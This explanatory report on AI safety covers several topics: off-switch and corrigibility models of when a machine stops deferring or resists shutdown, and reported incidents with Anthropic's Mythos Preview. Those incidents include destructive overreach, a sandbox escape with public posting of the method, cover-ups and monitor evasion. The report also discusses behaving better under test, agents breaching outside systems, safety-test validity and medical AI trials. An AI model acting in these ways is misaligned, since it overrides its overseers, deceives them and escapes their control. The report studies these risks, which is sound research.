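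| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% (it switches itself off) |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% (it acts) |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% (it acts) |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% (it acts) |

Suppose the person errs 20% of the time and the machine is 90% confident. If she refuses, the machine's confidence falls to about 69%, but the action is still worth about 0.8 on average, so the machine can take her objection fully into account and still go ahead.

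A machine should sometimes act without letting a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But the machine decides using its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and its calculation looks the same to it whether or not that estimate is correct. If it estimates a 0.9 probability of a good outcome and the true probability is 0.6, acting loses 2 points on average, whereas deferring to the same fallible person would have gained 3.2.

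A machine that is confident of its own benevolence is therefore hard to stop, whether or not the confidence is justified. This happens whenever the machine cares about the person and trusts its own judgement more than hers, even if it has no selfish goal or wish to survive.

An AI system can stop consulting people even when it expects their answers to mislead it only rarely. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that is 90% sure its client would like an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90. It stops asking her if it expects her answers to mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time. This threshold is so low because a wrong booking would do her little harm. Even a sensible client's answers could mislead the assistant, since it might mishear her or she might not know what she wants.

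Neth's deeper objection is that once people's answers can mislead the machine, whether it defers depends on the beliefs it started with. Somebody then has to get those beliefs right, which Neth presumes is just as hard as writing down human preferences correctly. The game was attractive because nobody had to write down those preferences correctly, since the machine would defer anyway.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err less when more is at stake, with

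π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and a larger β means a worse judge. With β = 5, the person wrongly stops the +10 action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action less than 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 7.9 to the machine that is 90% confident, so it asks. This is encouraging if people judge important matters best. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the model to any pattern of error, considers the original assumption typically unrealistic. A biologist may easily spot that an AI system has mislabelled a sample and have no idea whether the virus it designed is dangerous.

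Designers could try to fix this by making the machine less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making it less confident than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. Asking also takes people's time. When the machine is 90% confident, asking even a perfect judge adds only 2 points to the value of acting, so the machine will not ask if the interruption harms her by more than that.

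### When the machine knows something the person does not

Even if a person's judgement is perfect, a machine may not defer to her when the two have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, 2024) describes a machine that is about to run code to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the machine knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the machine cannot tell her what it knows.

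| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and approve when she has the new one, which earns 1 point on average. The pair do better if the machine asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can at worst fail harmlessly. That earns 1.75 points, more than any other policy.

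Nothing has gone wrong here, and the person is better off, but she has lost the chance to stop the old code only because the machine had information she lacked. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her. The more a system can see and work out, the closer it comes to knowing that much. Giving the person more information does not reliably help, because in some games it makes the machine defer less.

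### A wrong model of what people want

In the examples so far, the machine has a correct model of how its observations relate to human preferences. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers program that model incorrectly. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe one is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

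In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the risky action is harmful. The machine then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and it does not shut down when she orders it to. It may correctly infer that she wants it to stop, but its faulty formula turns that information into a reason to continue. These cases lower the overall average score by 2.5 points. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so she would be better off without the machine.

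Carey gets a better result with a shutdown command that the machine is built to obey regardless of its estimates. The person orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9 points. But the loss returns if the machine can find a route that avoids the place where the command works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then it shuts down even when it is working properly.

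He concludes that relying on one small, carefully checked mechanism is better than relying on everything in the machine's model of human values being correct. This seems right as engineering advice, since a switch should still work when the designers have made a mistake, which is when it is most valuable. But his own example shows that the mechanism needs protection too.

### When the uncertainty runs out

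As a machine learns what people want, it becomes more confident and moves down the table of error rates. Once it is 99.9% sure, it defers only to people who are almost never wrong. That may be acceptable if it has learned correctly, but if it hasn't, its uncertainty no longer protects people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the protection could disappear even earlier, because a machine that expects to learn what it needs to know later has a reason to avoid being switched off now. In the first version of the game, with odds of 0.6 and 0.4, a machine that could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide would expect to earn 6. It would expect only 4.6 from deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation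 of their game, in which the person's decision is the machine's only source of information.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates the danger with the example of a machine that has somehow concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. The machine asks people which colour they prefer because it is uncertain, but once it knows, it has no further reason to consult anyone.

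Russell replies that this machine is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. A machine that started with a suitably broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. It should ask even about doing nothing and continuing to observe, because people might object to that too, for instance if the machine were blocking a railway line. He adds that a small error in the machine's understanding of human preferences need not be a disaster. If the machine still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably do far better than by their own efforts.

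Yudkowsky answers that the machine can stop asking before it is certain, once it no longer expects to learn enough to make asking worthwhile. He also believes that any learning rule people now know how to write would lead a machine to values far from human ones. That claim is much stronger, and he doesn't demonstrate it in the exchange. Russell's 99.9% describes an error that is harmless by definition, but it is difficult to know in advance that the error will be harmless. As the essay says, the central disagreement between Yudkowsky and Russell is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

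Uncertainty keeps a machine deferential only if a person can still reduce it, so making the uncertainty permanent would not ensure deference. Some of it may be permanent anyway. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a machine that infers a goal from someone's choice cannot become certain of that goal if the same choice would also be best under another one. But Russell points out that a machine can average over doubts that no evidence will resolve, and then behave as if it had a definite goal. In the first version of the game, a person's answers carry no information if she errs half the time. Deferring to her is then worth −1, so the machine would switch itself off instead or, with better odds, act.

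These results all concern idealised machines that calculate expected values. Neth notes that no part of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a calculation, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to train the required uncertainty into them. Russell replies that future systems may combine trained networks with parts that people program directly. Until such systems exist, the game is better evidence about which goals would make deference reasonable than about how any existing chatbot will behave.

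It also includes only one person. Russell's list of unsolved problems includes how a machine should act when its decisions affect several people. If the vaccine system's operator lives in country A, which gets all the vaccines, a system that defers to him perfectly still does not protect the people of country B, who share the risk of an outbreak but cannot switch the system off.

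## Can a better-behaved model carry more risk?

A well-behaved AI system can do more harm than the worse-behaved one it replaces if people trust it with more. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, was the best-aligned model it had released so far by a significant margin. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

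### The careful guide on a harder climb

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) quotes in full the comparison Anthropic used to explain how a better-behaved model can carry more risk. An experienced mountain guide may be more careful than a novice and still put her clients in greater danger, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can lead them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

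Anthropic gave three reasons for comparing Mythos Preview to the experienced guide. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or pursues an aim of its own, especially if it is very good at attacking software. It also tends to solve problems in ways that would not occur to its users, so a quick look at its work is less likely to reveal a fault. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and less supervision. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff had already begun to do this.

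Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that the comparison is faulty because a client chooses the guide and the mountain, whereas most people are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is AI. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone at risk agreed to the climb, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's reasoning about risk, since an airline also gives its hardest routes to its best pilots.

### Fewer errors, more harm

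The reasoning comes down to a multiplication:

Expected harm = number of tasks × rate of serious errors × harm per error.

The table applies it to two invented models.

| | Tasks | Rate of serious errors | Serious errors | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Newer model | 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

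The newer model makes serious errors a fifth as often as the older one, but its expected harm is ten times as large. To reduce expected harm from 1,000 to the older model's level of 100, the developer would have to cut the error rate to 1 in 500,000.

The expected harm per task is 0.0001 for both models, so someone who hands over a single task runs no greater risk with the newer one. The whole increase in total harm comes from the nine million extra tasks. If every task brings the same benefit, the two models are equally safe in the balancing sense. But a regulator who limited total harm to 500 would allow the older model and forbid the newer one.

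The gap can widen if people stop checking the newer model's work closely. Suppose they catch 80% of the older model's errors before those errors do harm, but only 20% of the newer model's. The harm that gets through is then 20 for the older model and 800 for the newer one.

The average harm per error can also hide a tail risk. Perhaps 199 of the newer model's 200 errors each cause 1 unit of harm, and the remaining one causes 801. A developer who tests the model on 100,000 tasks before releasing it has only about a 1% chance of seeing that error.

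Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Mythos Preview. Before using the model widely as an agent, the company held a new 24-hour review of its alignment. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour appeared later, during complicated internal work. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a single test running on a shared server, and it shut down everyone's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, a tester told it to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

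The versions of Mythos Preview that did these things were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, the previous model. Anthropic then trained the model further and saw no incidents as severe in the final version. In rare cases, the earlier versions also tried to hide what they had done. The company's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none from the final version.

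These incidents support the idea that a model can misbehave less often but more seriously. They don't prove that the total risk rose, because Anthropic has not published the number of tasks or the harm per error. Its claim is a judgement by people who know the model well, rather than a calculation.

### Attempts and successes

In Anthropic's analysis, a model can do the kind of harm being assessed only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Better behavior reduces the number of attempts, but greater capability can raise the share that succeed. During training, for example, Mythos Preview tried to get around limits on its internet access in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. A later model that tried half as often but always succeeded would get around the limits two and a half times as often.

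Whether a model's misbehavior succeeds depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Anthropic tested this by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite records of models cheating on their training tasks so that an automatic monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one try at each record, the model never got the monitor's rating of the cheating below the level that Anthropic treats as severe. With up to 50 tries and access to the monitor's reasoning, it did so for about 40% of the kinds of cheating. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard on the monitor because the model doesn't get this sort of practice in training.

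In another test, the model had to carry out a secret task alongside an ordinary one. When it reasoned at length, it escaped detection about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. That rate is still low, but monitoring relies heavily on models being bad at hiding such tasks.

Anthropic also found a technical error in its own training process. In about 8% of training episodes, the program that scored the model's work could read the model's written reasoning. That could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic does not know whether the error had this effect. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models.

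Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, and it covers only use within the company because few outsiders had access to the model. Anthropic thought its errors in training and monitoring did not matter much for this model, but that the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable ones.

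### The breaches of July 2026

The next few months provided a rough test of Anthropic's reasoning. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

Each breach happened because the models could break into real systems, they went beyond what the testers had authorised, and the test environment failed to contain them. Removing any one of these causes would have prevented the harm.

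Some invented numbers can show how each cause affects the risk. Suppose the containment fails in one test in 100. An older model tries to exploit the failure 20% of the time, but its attempts to break into something succeed only 1% of the time, so it causes one breach in 50,000 tests. A newer model tries only 10% of the time, but half its attempts succeed, so it causes one breach in 2,000 tests. The newer model tries half as often but causes 25 times as many breaches. If the testers improved the containment so that it failed in only one test in 10,000, the newer model would cause one breach in 200,000 tests, fewer than the older model did with the weaker containment.

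The causes probably differed in importance between the two companies' incidents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had given them that goal, so their conduct was at fault as well as the containment. In a misconfigured test, by contrast, a model told to attack a practice target may attack a real one by mistake, which is still dangerous but is closer to an accident than to disobedience.

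The breaches therefore confirm one part of Anthropic's reasoning, that a lapse causes real damage when the model is skilled. They are weaker evidence on whether better-behaved models are riskier overall. Nobody has reported how often older models would have misbehaved in the same tests, and how a model behaves when told to attack computers is a poor guide to how it behaves when asked for a spreadsheet.

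The breaches also show that a good general score for conduct guarantees little. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 behaved much like Mythos Preview on most measures of alignment and took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic then found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. Yet Mythos 5 was one of the models involved in the breaches, and it did much worse than its successors in Anthropic's sandbox test.

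When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported that incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. It also reported that the two models had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. Greater uncertainty is reasonable even if the models had not become worse, because the incidents were evidence that the company's estimates of how often its models would stray and how well its tests would contain them could both be wrong.

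### Do safety tests measure safety?

Calling a model "the best-aligned so far" relies on tests, and a model can do better on some safety tests simply by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure how common this is. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Their method was as follows:

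1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of capability, such as mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.
2. They put the tests on the same scale and found the weighted combination of them on which the models differed most. This accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They arranged the scores on each safety test so that higher always meant safer.
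4. They calculated how closely the ranking of the models by safety matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the order is the same, 0% that the two are unrelated, and −100% that the order is reversed.

For comparison, tests of capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
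|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in its decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids seeking power and doing harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
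| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Scores on tests of a model's knowledge of good behaviour mostly rose with capability, while scores on tests of its actual behaviour mostly did not. A model can learn from its training text that flattery is dishonest and still flatter its users. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a rule because they found it hard to predict which test scores would follow capability. Even two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave different results. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another measure had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer who compared models by their Brier scores could therefore mistake a more knowledgeable model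 for a better-calibrated one.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers about medicines, patients are safer. The objection is to crediting safety research with an improvement that a larger model would have brought anyway. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

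The models in that study are now old, and some of its results have not held up as general rules. Ren and colleagues found that flattery got worse as models became more capable. Mythos Preview is far more capable than any model they tested, but in Anthropic's automated audit it did better than earlier models on all but two of more than 40 traits. So behavior does not have to get worse as capability grows, at least when developers train for good behavior.

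But the "best-aligned" model, Mythos Preview, did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on another test of conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models a record that made it look as if they had begun to sabotage safety research, then checked whether they continued. The final version of Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Its stated reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of those cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The setting is artificial, since Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage on its own in the institute's tests.

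A newer problem is that capable models can often tell when someone is testing them. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that in about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and this would not show up as a correlation with capability.

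Even a perfect test of conduct would measure only the rate of serious errors. It would not measure how many tasks people give the model or how much harm each error does, the two factors that rose in the example.

### The doomed climber

If a safer model attracts more use and more trust, safety work may itself add to the danger. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this idea to its extreme in *AI Safety* (2025). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip for a while but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she would fall from higher up.

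They argue that AI is in a similar position:

1. A serious failure of AI will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first serious failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

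It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which reasonable-looking steps lead to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. They don't apply the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising scalpels, for instance, does not make them more dangerous over time.

Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom because it behaved well, which gives some support to the third step. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* gives another example. Training on human preferences was meant to make models safer, but it arguably also made them useful enough to sell.

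However, this step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that AI would stay less powerful without the safety measures. One reader in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* pointed out that people seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising way to align very powerful systems. If the climber will go up with or without chalk, withholding it doesn't keep her near the ground. Another reader objected that the main safety measure some people propose is to stop or pause development. The argument gives no reason against that measure, which is like telling the climber to come down.

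The first step, that a serious failure is certain, doesn't hold if safety improves fast enough. If the chance of a failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one passes 99% within 500 years. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. In that case, delaying a failure isn't pointless, because it may never come.

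Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. This is correct but incomplete. If the harm from a failure doubled every ten years while its yearly chance halved, the expected harm each year would stay the same, and the total would keep growing for as long as AI existed. They doubt that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, for three reasons. Safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. Each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, safety may fall behind for a while, which will be worse the later it happens.

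These are reasons for doubt rather than proof. Aviation also depends on fallible people, and it became far safer even as aircraft grew larger and more numerous. But none of the crashes that engineers and regulators learned from could have destroyed the world.

The argument also depends on judging each choice by the first failure alone, which can give the wrong answer. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack would then be the much larger one on the town. They reply that the case of AI is less clear, because nobody is certain that the larger disasters will follow, and a small one might shock people into preventing them.

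A related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne develops the idea of accidents as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a useful warning would have to be bad enough to alarm everyone but not so bad that nobody could recover, and that companies would call a smaller accident a fixable technical fault. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a distant goal. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens.

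People may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they need to build a more powerful system quickly to defend against the next attack. The breaches of July 2026 were a much milder warning. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards, but within weeks Anthropic had released models that were even better at attacking software.

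Even if the argument works against chalk, it is weaker against some other protections. A mat under the cliff makes a fall from any height less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures can be worthwhile, but they think mats will also fail if the climb never ends, and may encourage the climber to go higher. A better sandbox for testing AI works like a mat. It would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whatever they were trying to do, and it doesn't make the model inside any more attractive to customers. But the developer might feel safe enough to test something more dangerous in it.

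## What do trials and field data show about the safety of helpful systems?

Most AI systems in daily use couldn't attack anyone's servers, and their effects on people are easier to count. Researchers can give a system to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups. These trials measure benefits well because researchers usually design them to detect benefits. Harms are harder to measure because they may be rarer, appear later, or affect people researchers don't follow up.

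### Driverless cars

The main benefit claimed for driverless cars is that they reduce harm. If they crash less often than human drivers, the same crash counts show that they are both beneficial and safer than the alternative. The inference from benefit to safety is therefore strongest for driverless cars.

Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, regularly publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports.

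| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The result depends on how well the two sets of miles match, because this is not a randomised trial. Waymo takes the human figures from police records and official mileage in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to the police. This adjustment makes the reduction larger, but it would still be about 74% without it. The other two rows have no such adjustment.

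Three serious crashes is a small sample, so Waymo may have been lucky. But even if the true average over this distance were nine, the rate would be about 85% below the human one. The result for injuries has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found an 80% reduction. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than human drivers did, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

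The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for judging how the taxis affect a city's roads, but it doesn't show whether the taxis drive better than a careful, sober person. Waymo says this is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

The cars are also much better at avoiding some kinds of crashes than others. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain.

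In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. This figure assumes that every mile the cars drove replaced a mile of human driving. A taxi ride that replaces a walk adds a car to the road, with a risk of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the cars would have prevented about 330 injury crashes. They would still reduce the total number of injury crashes if more than about 18% of their miles replaced human driving, which seems very likely.

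Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. If human drivers in these cities have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and about 7% of the time it would have none. Even a record of no fatal crashes would be only moderately good evidence that the cars prevent deaths.

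The comparison also doesn't cover freeways or snow, and it combines the results of many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A crash rate would not reveal the risk of a fault that all the cars share. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a bad software update could cause thousands of cars to make the same mistake at about the same time.

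These figures show that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the roads they use. That is strong evidence of safety in the balancing sense, but a regulator with a limit on fleet-wide accidents would need other evidence. Waymo says the figures are not meant to settle whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a separate review before releasing new software.

### Breast screening

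Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to breast screening with AI or to Sweden's standard procedure, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

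*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. A single radiologist might miss a cancer that a second would have caught, and false alarms are another possible harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women in which doctors called back 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group for more tests. The rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups.

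To check for missed cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They decided beforehand that AI would pass if it raised the rate of these cancers by less than 20%. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly.

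The trial therefore showed that AI is unlikely to increase missed cancers by much, while it saves a good deal of work. It did not establish that AI reduces missed cancers, because the 12% difference amounts to about 11 women out of 106,000 and could be due to chance. AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of the cancers present (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

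The 20% margin resembles the threshold sense of "safe", because finding extra cancers could not make up for exceeding it. But it limits the risk relative to current practice, rather than the total risk. An AI system that missed many cancers could still pass if the programme adopting it already missed just as many.

The trial has not yet shown whether finding the extra cancers will save lives. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. AI may have found some of the others earlier than a later screening would have, but some might never have caused any trouble, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but cancers that would never have become dangerous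 can look the same. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer with about three years of medical training instead of a doctor. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers an assistant called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As the officer fills in a patient's record, the assistant checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

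*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the assistant to half of the officers in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which officers had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, a large benefit if the ratings are right. But two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error, and OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. Officers with AI also typically spent 16 minutes on each visit instead of 13.

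The study could not confirm that fewer errors in the records made patients healthier, although they should. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

A team that included some of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial that measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients who saw 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

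These raw figures are slightly better for the officers without AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the assistant may have made no difference. Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, so the assistant seems to improve the officers' work, but nobody has yet shown that it improves their patients' health.

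The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. In the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers did not blame the assistant for any of these events. A panel examined 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the assistant's advice in about a fifth of all cases, so if they followed bad advice as often as good, they fully followed about eight of these 42.

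This review could find problems only with the alerts that appeared, but an assistant can also do harm by failing to raise one. In the earlier study, the doctors found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the assistant's last signal about treatment was green. An officer who takes green to mean everything is fine might stop looking for mistakes. The lower error rate in the AI group suggests that any such effect was smaller than the benefit, but neither study measured the effect separately.

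A good alert can also fail to prevent harm. Korom and colleagues report that an infant in the AI group died after the assistant had repeatedly advised checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The alerts were not reliably visible at that early stage, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. This death shows why a trial has to test the software, screen and staff together. A young adult in the other group died after the assistant, running silently in the background, had flagged signs of danger in alerts that the officer could not see. That death is a reminder that withholding a helpful system also has risks.

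Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in the summary of their trial, but they warn in the discussion that the lack of a difference in harms "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". The warning is right because, according to simulations they cite, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events as rare as hospital stays and deaths.

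### When the help is taken away

All the studies so far measured how people fared while the AI was working. A system might also do harm by making people worse at their jobs without it, and this harm would not appear until the system was unavailable.

Some evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening. But in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when doctors who had got used to the software worked without it.

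A study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it matters because a missed growth can become a cancer.

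The study was observational, however. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. The later patients might have been healthier, or the centres might have become busier and the examinations more hurried. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not adjust for what they had not recorded. The doctors were all experienced, so the result may not apply to trainees, who might lose more or never learn the skill. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear.

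A better study would give AI to some doctors at random, take it away after a few months, and compare how the two groups did without it. Until someone does this, loss of skill is a plausible but unproven explanation for the Polish result.

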